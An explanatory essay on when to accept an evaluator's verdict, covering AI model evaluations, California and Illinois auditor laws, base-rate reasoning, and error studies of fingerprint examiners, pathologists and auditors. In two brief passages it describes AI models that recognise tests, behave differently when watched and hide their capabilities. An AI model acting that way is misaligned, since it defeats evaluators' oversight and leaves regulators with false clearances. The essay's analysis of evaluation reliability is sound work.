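# Accepting an evaluator's verdict: competence, conclusions and verification

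## Evaluators, credentials and verdicts

An evaluator is a person or organisation that examines something and reports a conclusion for other people to use. Auditors examine company accounts, laboratories test blood samples and electrical goods, and a young field of firms and nonprofits now evaluates AI systems. The people who use these conclusions seldom have the time, skill or access to reach them on their own, but they usually know something about the evaluator, such as its qualifications, its past work and who pays it. Lawyers, auditors and philosophers of testimony have long asked how far such information can justify accepting a particular conclusion, and when somebody has to examine the conclusion itself. The problem has become pressing for AI because legislators and companies have begun to rely on outside evaluators before settling how anyone would notice a wrong report.

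Suppose a developer wants to release a new AI model. An outside evaluator spends two weeks with it, gives it a series of hacking tasks, and reports that the model cannot break into a well-defended computer network without expert human help. A regulator who has the report must decide whether to allow the release.

The regulator is the relying party, the one who acts on the evaluator's conclusion. An insurer, a customer, a court or a member of the public could also be one. The sentence about breaking into networks is the verdict, a specific conclusion about a specific object. Verdicts are narrower than their wording suggests. This one covers a single version of the model, with the tools and safeguards present during the evaluation, on the tasks the evaluator chose. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, says in NPR's *This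 is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from such results about behaviour outside the specific settings of the test. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay by Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent AI assurance, adds that a system which passed last month may behave differently today.

The verdict is also a clearance, a report that the evaluator did not find a dangerous property. If the model had broken into the test network, the evaluator could have shown the regulator the logs. A clearance has no such direct evidence behind it. It rests on failed attempts to find such a property, so anyone weighing it has to know how hard the evaluator tried.

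Competence is an evaluator's general ability to reach correct conclusions in a particular field. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues, which list privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, biased outputs and physical safety among the kinds of expertise that a proper evaluation may need. A team that is excellent at finding biased outputs may be a beginner at network intrusion.

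A credential is a formal statement by a third party that an evaluator meets some standard of competence or independence. Standing is broader and covers everything the relying party knows in the evaluator's favour apart from the evidence for the verdict at hand, including credentials, reputation, track record and independence. In AI evaluation, standing is mostly informal. Fathom describes a field that runs on reputation and personal networks, in which a large company looking for an evaluation calls one of a handful of recognised names. Independence is harder to establish. NPR reports that METR, a prominent evaluation nonprofit, has disclosed an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies because it works with their unreleased models and uses their products for free.

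Verification means obtaining evidence about the verdict itself, not only about who gave it. The regulator's staff might rerun some of the hacking tasks, read the records of the failed attempts, or hand the model to a second team. The line between verification and standing is not always sharp. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that it had four business days with an OpenAI model. Under the voluntary AEF-1 standard for evaluators, twenty or more are often necessary. This fact is neither a credential nor a test result, but it bears on one verdict and hardly at all on SecureBio's general ability, so a regulator who reads it has begun, in a small way, to verify that verdict.

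### Belief, action and who does the checking

Whether the regulator should "trust" the evaluator involves at least three separate questions, and it is easy to mistake a good answer to one for an answer to another.

One question is whether the evaluator's standing gives the regulator good reason to believe the verdict. People often form beliefs this way, and reasonably so, about medicines, bridges and tinned food. The strength of that reason depends largely on how reliably evaluators with such standing reach true verdicts of this kind. For the clearance to be right, the evaluator has to be good at this sort of test, and nothing must have spoiled this particular one. Standing is decent evidence of the evaluator's ability, though qualified people do make mistakes. It is much weaker evidence that the test was sound. A model that recognises a test can behave differently in it, and the OpenAI researcher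 Dan Selsam has written, in a statement that NPR quotes, that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in contexts where they believe themselves unwatched. An evaluator with spotless credentials who tested such a model might honestly report a false clearance.

A separate question is whether the regulator may act on the verdict. Belief does not settle it, because the stakes enter as well. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the hacking capability in spite of the favourable report, *L* the loss from releasing such a model, and *C* the cost of holding the release back until someone has checked. If the check would reliably catch the error, waiting is worth its price when

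*p* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose the regulator puts *p* at 2 per cent, meaning it is 98 per cent confident in the evaluator. If the loss would be ten times the cost of waiting, the left-hand side is 0.2*C* and the regulator should let the release proceed. If the loss would be a hundred times the cost of waiting, the left-hand side is 2*C* and the regulator should wait, even though its confidence in the evaluator is the same. Similarly, a report from an unknown tester with no credentials that the model *did* break in might give the regulator sufficient reason for a short pause, even if the regulator thinks the report is probably mistaken.

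Relying parties don't each need to employ their own hackers to have a verdict verified. A regulator, for example, may need only good grounds for thinking that somebody competent has examined it. The regulator should be able to say who examined the verdict, what they looked at, and whether they were free to report a disagreement. Otherwise the developer may assume that the evaluator's accreditor checks the evaluator's reports, the evaluator may assume that the regulator will, and the regulator may assume that the checking was finished before the report arrived. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, argues in Jefferson Public Radio's report that evaluators should share the results of their work so that other evaluators can judge its quality. If evaluators did this routinely, a regulator could point to a check that had taken place.

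So the regulator could, without contradiction, believe the clearance, refuse to act on it until a second team has repeated the hardest tasks, and never run a test of its own.

### What a credential certifies

The usual forms of credential are certification of a person, certification of a process and accreditation of an organisation. A third party has to examine different things before issuing each one. The UK government's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance considers all three.

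The most familiar kind of credential is the certification of a person. An examining body tests a candidate's knowledge or counts years of experience, and often binds the holder to a code of conduct. It does not check the verdicts the holder later signs. For the imaginary regulator, a certified lead tester is evidence that someone on the team knew what to do, but not of what the team did in those two weeks.

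When an outside body certifies a process, it confirms that an organisation follows a documented way of working. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers management systems for AI, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify those systems, as a report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA notes. An auditor of a management system checks some records to see whether staff carried out and recorded the steps in the procedure. A hacking evaluation could follow every documented step and still use tasks too easy or too artificial to reveal a model's hacking capability.

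An accreditation body examines organisations that themselves test, inspect or certify, and attests that each is competent for a stated range of work. ISO/IEC 17011 sets the rules for accreditation bodies. ISO/IEC 17025 sets the requirements for testing and calibration laboratories, the established organisations most similar to those that test AI models. Accreditation comes closer than other credentials to checking individual results. Assessors watch laboratory staff at work and read files from finished jobs, and laboratories compare their measurements with those of other laboratories on the same item. The assessors therefore examine a sample of results, from which they infer competence. A given customer's report is very unlikely to be in that sample, and the laboratory issues most of its reports after the assessors have left.

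This is harder to do for AI evaluations than for laboratory tests of water or steel. A comparison between laboratories is most informative when the organiser knows the right answer in advance. For a hacking evaluation, that would take a model whose true abilities are already known, which the organiser would probably have to build for the purpose. Accreditation also needs an agreed method for assessing a laboratory, and Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's essay that no hard standards yet define sufficient testing. Brown would still build accreditation first, because clients currently cannot tell from outside whether a firm can do the work. Fathom concedes in the essay that the credentials now on offer often prove very little. Fathom sponsored California's new law on verification organisations and has an interest in the growth of such schemes, so its concession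 deserves more weight than the recommendation to build accreditation.

NTIA collected public comments on the same subject and reached a more guarded conclusion. It saw a need for auditor certification, and quoted the American accountants' institute in favour of licensing, ethical standards and "independent quality control and oversight (e.g. peer review and inspection)". Inspection differs from the other measures because an inspector opens the files of finished audits and can find a wrong conclusion in them. NTIA also worried that stringent credentials could restrict the supply of evaluators, and that formally independent auditors may not be independent in practice when those who pay "capture" them. It suggested that openness about an audit's methods and goals may be the most important check on quality, with or without credentials. This favours verification, because a published method lets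 outsiders look for the flaw in a particular verdict.

### The auditor laws of 2026 and the White House accord

California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, one of which, SB 813, creates a credential. Its final text, available on the legislative tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. An IVO is an AI auditor with a state designation. The "verification" is the auditor's own work and does not include a second check of its conclusion.

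An applicant must document its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must then consider at least whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, whether it employs people with sufficient technical expertise, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether it is free of the assessed company's control. The assessed company may pay an IVO at market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result. These requirements all concern the organisation's standing. Once designated, the organisation files an annual report with the agency and the legislature that summarises its standards and methods and lists changes in its governance, funding and application details, but the report is not required to include findings. The provision closest to covering findings allows a designation to be suspended or terminated for material misrepresentations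 in audit reports, which do not include honest mistakes.

No developer has to hire an IVO under SB 813. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Earlier drafts would have given verdicts far more weight. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that one version had private bodies certify AI models and gave developers of certified models a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care in lawsuits over injury or property damage. A court would have had to start from the certifier's verdict, and the injured person would have had to overturn it. A later draft, of June 2026, dropped the certifying bodies and told a state commission to write safety standards for AI systems themselves. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis,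 *SB 813* (2026), the commission would have asked whether a would-be IVO was capable of verifying that a system "has achieved and will maintain" an appropriate level of risk. The legislature removed that too. The law still provides a way to recognise evaluators, but it specifies almost nothing about what their conclusions have to establish.

The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry. From 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). To register, an auditor must supply its name and contact details, the state laws under which it audits, any certifications it holds, a description of its services of up to 500 words, and an operating procedure that names the standards it applies and gives the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. It does not have to pass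 an examination or meet a minimum qualification. When it conducts an audit, the people involved must collectively have the necessary skills, the firm may not audit its own work, and nobody on the audit may seek a job with the client while it lasts. Licensed accountants can meet most of these duties by following their own profession's rules. The registry must display a prominent notice that registration is not an endorsement by the state.

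AB 1405 does more about findings than SB 813. The auditor's report must contain the results, the documentation needed to show their basis, and a description of limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. Someone checking the audit later would want all of this. But the report goes to the audited company, and the statute doesn't require anyone to publish it or file it with the state, so a regulator that wanted to see the gaps would have to obtain the report some other way. The statute also doesn't provide for routine review of the report's contents, though the agency may investigate when somebody alleges a violation.

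The two laws share a definition that limits them further. A "covered AI audit" assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The evaluator in the imaginary case instead tested what a model can do. Such a test might form part of a covered audit of the developer's procedure for measuring hacking ability, but on its own it may fall outside the registry.

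Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, goes further than both Californian laws by making audits compulsory. The version engrossed by the Senate applies to developers with annual revenues above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028 they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and retain an independent third party every year to audit compliance. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the outcome. The auditor gets unredacted access to the materials it reasonably needs, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

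The auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain material deviations, assess internal controls, describe its method and the information it reviewed, and sign the report. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Outsiders can therefore read the verdict and some of how the auditor reached it, but the bill does not require anyone to test it.

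It is unclear how far such an audit would address the hacking question. The audited section also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor who read this literally might feel obliged to check whether the developer's claim about hacking is true. But the section exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that repeated a respected evaluator's mistaken clearance would very likely be exempt, so the audit could find full compliance while the model remained dangerous.

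No law backs the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories commit to technical controls on their models, an internal team that makes sure those controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems. The external party assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method.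 The companies are to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings. Each company therefore picks its own evaluator, and the accord provides for the evaluator's report to go only to a committee of that company's board.

With all four instruments in force, the imaginary regulator could learn that the evaluator held a designation, appeared on a registry and took no fee contingent on the result. It would still have no second opinion on whether the model can hack, even in Illinois, where it could also read an edited account of whether the developer follows its own procedures.

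In June 2026 Anthropic published a proposal for independent review of companies that develop advanced AI systems, itself included. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, each developer would have to engage a qualified independent evaluator and give it access to the unredacted risk report and the most capable models. The evaluator would make its own assessment of the risks and publish a review stating whether it disagrees with any of the developer's key claims, especially about the level of risk. A named outsider would then be on record about the developer's verdict, but readers would still have to accept the outsider's own verdict on the basis of its standing.

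Conflicts of interest would also remain a concern. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assemblymember behind the auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that she hears from evaluators who feel they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Governor Gavin Newsom has asked a group of experts to recommend in November 2026 whether California should require evaluators embedded in the companies that build the most powerful systems, and whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit.

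## Why a competent evaluator's verdict may still be wrong

Competence makes a correct verdict more likely, but the verdict also depends on other conditions, any of which can fail while the rest hold. The evaluator who reported that the imaginary model could not hack may be as able as anyone in the field. The regulator still needs the question to lie within that field, the developer to have given enough access, the tests to measure what the verdict is about, the staff to have done the work properly this time, and the evaluator to have reported the results candidly.

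People don't always notice when a question takes them outside their field. Suppose some excellent chemists report that a model could not help an untrained person make a poison gas. They can judge whether the model's instructions are chemically sound, but whether a beginner could follow them in a garage depends on how people pick up practical skills, which chemists may know little about.

An evaluator who knows exactly what to do may still lack the access to do it. If the developer's interface ends every session after an hour, and the model would need six hours to break in, every attempt will fail. The evaluator could truthfully report that the model did not break in within an hour, but the verdict would be wrong if it left out the time limit.

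A method can also measure something other than what the verdict claims. An evaluator with unlimited access might give the model 500 multiple-choice questions about network security, mark them all correctly, and conclude from a poor score that the model cannot hack. The score measures what the model knows about hacking, but a model with patchy knowledge might still get into a network by trying thousands of things in turn.

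Competent evaluators still make mistakes. One might mistype a network address while setting up a hacking test, so that the model's attacks never reach their target. The logs would then show two hundred failed attacks, just as they would for a model that could not hack.

An evaluator might also test the model competently and see it break in on three of two hundred attempts. The developer objects that those three runs were unusual, and the evaluator, hoping to work with the developer again, leaves them out of the report.

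Credentials and reputation are much better evidence for some of these conditions than for others. An accreditation that covers network intrusion is good evidence that the question lay within the evaluator's field, and a fee that doesn't depend on the result makes candour more likely. Neither would help the regulator discover the one-hour limit or the mistyped address. If the report describes its methods, an attentive reader could spot the time limit and the multiple-choice questions, but not the mistyped address or the three missing runs. Most of these failures also make a clearance more likely, because a test that doesn't work usually finds nothing. This is part of why it is harder to show that a capability is absent than that it is present.

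If each of the five conditions holds 97 per cent of the time, and they fail independently, all five hold only about 86 per cent of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). A verdict can still be true when a condition fails. The tester who mistyped the address, for example, was right by luck if the model really can't hack. A verdict can also be false when every condition held, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will fail two hundred in a row about 82 per cent of the time. Whether an evaluator had good grounds for a verdict is therefore a separate question from whether the verdict is true, and some studies of professionals measure the first while others measure the second.

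### From the evaluator's reliability to a single clearance

Suppose someone has tested the whole evaluation process on many models whose true abilities were already known, and the evaluator detected 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and cleared 95 per cent of the harmless ones. A regulator with a cleared model needs to know how likely that model is to be dangerous. Neither figure gives that probability, because they were measured separately on models known to be dangerous and models known to be harmless.

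Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, converts one kind of figure into the other. It needs one more number, the share of dangerous models among all those that come to the evaluator, which statisticians call the base rate. Write *D* for "the model is dangerous", *H* for "the model is harmless" and *C* for "the evaluator clears it". The rule is then

P(*D* | *C*) = P(*C* | *D*) × P(*D*) / [P(*C* | *D*) × P(*D*) + P(*C* | *H*) × P(*H*)].

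The expression on the left is the probability that a model is dangerous given that the evaluator has cleared it. On the right, the top line is the share of all models that are dangerous and slip through, and the bottom line is the share of all models that the evaluator clears, rightly or wrongly. An evaluator that detects 90 per cent of dangerous models clears the other 10 per cent, so P(*C* | *D*) is 0.10, and P(*C* | *H*) is 0.95. If 5 per cent of models are dangerous, then

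P(*D* | *C*) = (0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.005 / 0.9075 ≈ 0.0055,

or 0.55 per cent. The same sum is easier to follow in whole models. Out of 10,000 models, 500 are dangerous and the evaluator misses 50 of them. It also clears 9,025 of the 9,500 harmless ones. That makes 9,075 clearances, of which 50 are wrong. The table repeats the calculation for two higher base rates.

| Dangerous models in 10,000 | Wrong clearances | Right clearances | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
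|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 50 | 9,025 | 0.55% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 500 | 4,750 | 9.5% |
| 8,000 (80%) | 800 | 1,900 | 29.6% |

The evaluator is equally skilled in all three rows. Its overall share of correct verdicts falls only from 94.75 per cent in the top row to 91 per cent in the bottom row, yet a clearance in the bottom row is more than fifty times as likely to be wrong. A clearance from this evaluator always divides the odds that a model is dangerous by 9.5 (0.95 / 0.10). Odds of 1 to 19 fall to about 1 to 180, which few people would worry about, but odds of 4 to 1 fall to about 0.42 to 1, which is still a serious risk.

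The same evaluator's clearances therefore deserve less trust as dangerous models become more common, even if its skill has not declined. If an evaluator had worked for years on models too weak to do much harm, over 99 per cent of its clearances would have held up, mostly because few of the models were dangerous. That track record would be a poor guide to its clearances of the next generation if half of those models were dangerous.

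The base rate also affects what the regulator should do. Under the previous section's rule, holding a release back for a reliable check is worthwhile when the probability of a missed danger times the resulting loss exceeds the loss from waiting. The loss from a missed danger would therefore have to be more than about 180 times the loss from waiting at a base rate of 5 per cent, 10.5 times at 50 per cent and about 3.4 times at 80 per cent.

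Reports of danger, by contrast, become more reliable as dangerous models become more common. When 5 per cent of models are dangerous, this evaluator makes 450 correct reports of danger and 475 false ones per 10,000 models, so a report is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. When 80 per cent are dangerous, nearly 99 per cent of its reports of danger are right. How far to trust the evaluator therefore depends on which kind of verdict it gave and which population of models it was judging.

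In practice a regulator would know none of these numbers precisely. The base rate has to come from similar models, and people can reasonably disagree about which models are similar. Comparing the new model with everything on the market will give a lower starting figure than comparing it with the same developer's last three. Two people who made these different comparisons could read the same report, agree about the evaluator's skill, and still trust the verdict to different degrees. The detection rate is just as uncertain. If new models often recognised tests and hid what they could do, the rate might drop from 90 to 50 per cent. At a base rate of 50 per cent, that drop would raise the chance that a cleared model was dangerous from 9.5 to 34.5 per cent.

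### A hundred verdicts together

Over a few years, a regulator might accept a hundred reports. It can have good reason to believe each of them while being almost sure that some are wrong. The philosopher David Makinson described this kind of situation in 1965, in what is now called the preface paradox. A careful author has checked every statement in a book, and so has good reason to believe each one. But the author also knows that earlier books written with the same care turned out to contain mistakes, and so has good reason to admit in the preface that this one surely does too. These beliefs can't all be true, yet the author seems entirely reasonable in holding them.

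Suppose each of the regulator's hundred verdicts is 95 per cent likely to be right, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them are right is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0059,

or about 0.6 per cent. The regulator should expect about five mistakes, and has no idea where they are. It doesn't take a hundred verdicts for the problem to appear, either. With fourteen, an error somewhere in the set is already more likely than not.

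The paradox depends on three principles, each plausible on its own. The first is that it is rational to believe something that is very probable on the evidence. The second is that if it is rational to believe each of two things, it is rational to believe both together. The third is that it is never rational to believe a contradiction. The first principle permits the regulator to believe each verdict, and repeated use of the second permits it to believe that all hundred are right. But the first also permits it to believe that at least one is wrong, since that is 99.4 per cent probable. The regulator would then believe a contradiction, which the third principle rules out.

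Many philosophers give up the second principle. Each verdict the regulator adds brings another 5 per cent risk of error, so reasons that are good enough for believing each verdict are not good enough for believing all of them together. Others keep that principle and give up the first, saying that the regulator should not believe any of the verdicts outright, only regard each as 95 per cent likely. On that view, people would have very few beliefs left, because most of what anyone believes about medicines, bridges or yesterday's news is no more certain than these verdicts.

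The regulator doesn't have to settle the dispute, because both sides agree on the probabilities. It can keep treating each verdict as 95 per cent likely to be right. Some of the hundred verdicts are almost certainly wrong, but the 5 per cent already allows for that. If the regulator learned that exactly one was wrong, its confidence in each should rise to 99 per cent. But it should not tell the public that no dangerous model has been released because evaluators cleared every one. To be 95 per cent confident of that claim about a hundred models, it would need verdicts that were each 99.95 per cent likely to be right.

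Each of the excellent clearances in the top row of the table has only a 0.55 per cent chance of being wrong, but among a hundred of them there is a 42 per cent chance of at least one dangerous model. A regulator could therefore have good grounds for accepting every clearance as it came in and also for setting some money aside to check for dangerous models among those cleared.

The chance that all hundred verdicts are right depends heavily on whether the evaluators' errors are independent. If they all used the same test, such as one faulty benchmark, they would tend to make mistakes together. In the extreme case, there would be a 95 per cent chance that every verdict was right and a 5 per cent chance that every verdict was wrong. The regulator would still expect five wrong verdicts on average. It would be much more likely to have none than if the errors were independent, but also more likely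 to have a hundred.

### Fingerprint examiners and known answers

To find out how often qualified people are wrong, researchers need cases with known answers. After the FBI misidentified a print in the 2004 Madrid bombing investigation, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) created such cases for fingerprint examiners in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*. They paired latents, which are marks left by accident, for example at a crime scene, with exemplars, which are clear prints taken from known people. Of the 744 pairs, 520 came from the same finger and 224 from different fingers. The researchers wanted the pairs to be hard, so they searched an FBI database of more than 58 million people for close lookalikes to use in the different-finger pairs.

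The 169 examiners were practising professionals with a median of ten years' experience, and 83 per cent held a certification. Most had volunteered, and all knew they were taking part in a study. Each received about 100 randomly assigned pairs of prints and first decided whether the latent print was usable. If it was, the examiner identified the two prints as coming from the same finger, excluded that possibility, or called the comparison inconclusive.

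In a study by Ulery and colleagues, fingerprint examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a rate of 0.1 per cent. They made false exclusions in 7.5 per cent of comparisons of prints from the same finger. The researchers think professional culture explains part of the difference, because examiners regard a false identification as the worse mistake. These are true error rates because the researchers knew whose finger had made every print. However, the examiners worked alone, without the second examiner and other safeguards that laboratories use, and no two examiners made the same false identification.

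Certification was a poor guide to whether a verdict was right. Five examiners made the six false identifications. Three were certified, one was not, and one had not answered the question, which roughly matches the make-up of the whole group. Certified examiners reached a definite conclusion more often, but their rate of false exclusions was not significantly different. Years of experience showed no significant relation to accuracy. With only six false identifications, the study could hardly have detected a difference in that kind of error, so its results do not show that certification is worthless. A court that hears that a witness is certified learns that the witness can usually reach a conclusion, but learns little about whether this particular conclusion is wrong.

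Examiners were in much the same position as the author in the preface paradox, although many did not seem to know it. Eighty-five per cent of them wrongly excluded at least one pair during the test, yet 65 per cent had said they were unaware of having made such a mistake since their training. The difficulty they assigned to an exclusion was a good predictor of whether it was right, but eleven examiners described a total of thirteen wrong exclusions as very easy or obvious.

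The study also illustrates the base-rate problem with real data. Prints from the same finger made up 59 per cent of the comparisons, and 99.8 per cent of identifications were right but only 88.9 per cent of exclusions. At the same error rates, about 98 per cent of exclusions would be right if a fifth of the comparisons came from the same finger, and only about 57 per cent if nine-tenths did. Police laboratories handle both kinds of mixture. The prints often match when detectives already have a suspect from other evidence, but most of the candidates from a database search are the wrong person.

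A follow-up, the LPE Black Box Study 2022, came out in 2025. To and Cuellar (2026) report in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that 156 examiners each received 20 pairs of prints from the same finger and 80 from different fingers, without being told the proportions. The examiners wrongly excluded 4.2 per cent of the same-finger pairs and wrongly identified 0.2 per cent of the different-finger pairs as matches. One participant made most of the false identifications, so the average overstates the rate of that error for nearly all the examiners and greatly understates it for one. The FBI's database had grown by then and could produce closer lookalikes, but the researchers found no evidence that this had raised the rate of false identifications.

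Counting unusable prints, examiners wrongly excluded 5.3 per cent of same-finger pairs in the 2011 study and 4.2 per cent in the newer one, only a modest improvement. The share of exclusions that were wrong fell much more, from 11 per cent to 1.5 per cent (roughly 120 of about 8,070, based on the response counts that To and Cuellar give). Most of that fall comes from the different mixture of same-finger and different-finger pairs. With the older study's mixture, about 8 per cent of exclusions would have been wrong at the newer error rates.

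Error rates also depend on how researchers count "inconclusive" decisions. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected to a study of handwriting examiners that reported 114 false matches in 3,713 decisions, or 3.1 per cent. Those decisions included inconclusive ones, which can't be false matches. Without them the rate is 114 in 3,166, or 3.6 per cent. Excluding inconclusive decisions also raises the 2011 rate of false exclusions for fingerprints from 7.5 to about 11 per cent. The lower figure may be useful to a laboratory manager who wants to know how often an examiner makes a harmful error, but a defendant whose examiner has already reached a definite conclusion needs the higher one.

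An error rate averaged over many prints may also be a poor guide to the risk of error for the print in court. In the 2011 study, four of the five latents that led to false identifications came from galvanised metal that technicians had treated with cyanoacrylate and a light grey powder, which can make the ridges appear light instead of dark, although only 18 per cent of the latents in the different-finger pairs were of that type. An examiner who quoted the overall rate of 0.1 per cent when testifying about such a print would be understating the risk.

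The same examiner can also decide differently on another day. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 of the original participants on 25 of their old pairs about seven months later. About one definite verdict in ten changed, although the examiners' training and the images were the same. Examiners repeated 89.1 per cent of their identifications and 90.1 per cent of their exclusions. Most of the changed decisions became inconclusive, so outright reversals were rare.

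Real criminal cases are harder to learn from, because the truth usually stays unknown. *Fingerprint evidence in exoneration cases* (2026) examines convictions of people whom the courts later cleared. Of 218 fingerprint reports in those cases, 139 kept the same result throughout and 79 did not. These figures don't give an error rate, because the sample includes only cases in which the justice system had failed. An identification of an innocent defendant may also be correct, since the person may have touched the object for a harmless reason. In 53 of the reports, examiners consistently excluded the person who was later exonerated. That person was convicted anyway, so the failure in those cases was in how other people used the verdict.

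### Pathologists and disagreement

A medical diagnosis often can't be checked against a known correct answer. A pathologist who reads a breast biopsy must assign it to one of several categories, although the cells vary continuously from normal to cancerous. The Breast Pathology study, or B-Path, therefore compared pathologists' diagnoses with those of a panel of three internationally recognised specialists. The specialists read every slide separately, then met to agree on a diagnosis wherever they had differed.

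The researchers drew 240 biopsies from 19,498 cases in New Hampshire and Vermont. They chose at random within each category but deliberately took a large share from the difficult ones, atypia (abnormal-looking cells that raise a woman's risk of cancer) and ductal carcinoma in situ, or DCIS (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts). Each of 115 practising pathologists from eight US states then read 60 cases, for 6,900 diagnoses in all. They saw one slide per case and could not ask for more slides or a colleague's opinion, which they might have done at work.

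The pathologists' diagnoses matched the panel's 75.3 per cent of the time. Agreement was 96 per cent for invasive cancer, 87 per cent for benign tissue without atypia, 84 per cent for DCIS and 48 per cent for atypia. In the atypia cases, 35 per cent of readings gave a less serious diagnosis than the panel's and 17 per cent gave a more serious one.

The study found that pathologists disagreed with a panel's diagnosis about a quarter of the time, but this doesn't mean they were wrong that often, because the panel's members also disagreed with each other. They independently reached the same diagnosis in only 75 per cent of cases, and for atypia their first readings matched the final consensus 80 per cent of the time. In one biopsy, two of the three specialists at first missed a tiny area of invasive cancer. The researchers also had no evidence that the panel's categories predicted patients'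 outcomes better than the participants' categories did. Disagreement still limits accuracy, because when two pathologists place one biopsy in different categories, at most one of them can be right. The patient's treatment may then depend on which pathologist read the slide.

Pathologists with stronger credentials or more experience agreed with the panel somewhat more often. Agreement was 81 per cent for those with a primary academic post and 74 per cent for those with no academic affiliation. It was 80 per cent for those who read at least twenty breast cases a week and 72 per cent for those who read fewer than five. Pathologists with specialist training or a reputation for expertise agreed about five percentage points more often than those without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. All these differences are much smaller than the 48-point gap in agreement between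 atypia and invasive cancer. A patient deciding how far to rely on a diagnosis would therefore learn more from which diagnosis it is than from the pathologist's credentials and experience.

She could also ask how sure the pathologist is. Agreement was 79 per cent when the pathologists felt fairly confident and 60 per cent when they did not. It was 63 per cent in cases for which they would have liked a second opinion and 82 per cent in the others. Most qualifications cover years of work and can't show how sure a pathologist is about a particular slide.

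B-Path included so many hard cases that its overall figure exaggerates disagreement in ordinary practice. Elmore, Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Variability in Pathologists’ Interpretations of Individual Breast Biopsy Slides*, corrected for this by combining the results with data on how common each diagnosis is among women aged 50 to 59. According to The ASCO Post, disagreement on a single slide then falls to about 8 per cent. This is reassuring for most women who have a biopsy, but not for those diagnosed with atypia. The panel would have judged 53.6 per cent of atypia diagnoses too serious and 8.6 per cent not serious enough, so it would have confirmed fewer than four in ten. For DCIS it would have confirmed about seven in ten. Benign biopsies are far more common than atypia, so the small proportion that pathologists misread as atypia makes up a large share of all the atypia they report.

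### Auditors and missing evidence

Inspectors of company audits mostly check whether the auditor had enough evidence, which does not settle whether the auditor's opinion was right. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, reviews the files of selected audits each year. Part I.A of its inspection reports lists serious deficiencies, where the firm issued its opinion without "sufficient appropriate audit evidence" to support it.

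*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that inspectors reviewed 64 audits at each of the four largest firms in 2025. Deloitte and EY each had a deficiency rate of 5 per cent, PwC 9 per cent and KPMG 13 per cent. The combined rate was 8 per cent, down from 20 per cent in 2024 and 26 per cent in 2023. The next two firms did much worse, although both had improved. Inspectors found deficiencies in 10 of 29 audits by BDO (34 per cent) and 9 of 27 by Grant Thornton (33 per cent), down from 60 and 48 per cent in 2024.

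Rates are higher still in other parts of the profession. The PCAOB put the rate for all the firms it inspected in 2024 at 39 per cent. Its inspectors found faults in 66 per cent of the brokerage firm audits it selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

A deficient audit resembles the hacking test with the mistyped address. The accounts may be accurate, in which case the auditor gave the right opinion without doing enough work to support it. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, rightly stresses that a deficiency does not necessarily mean that the accounts were misstated. But investors rely on an audit opinion because of the work behind it, and if that work is missing, they are unknowingly relying on the company's own word.

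An inspection without findings doesn't prove that an audit was right, because inspectors concentrate on certain parts of each audit. At Deloitte, for example, they examined revenue most often, in 51 of the 64 audits.

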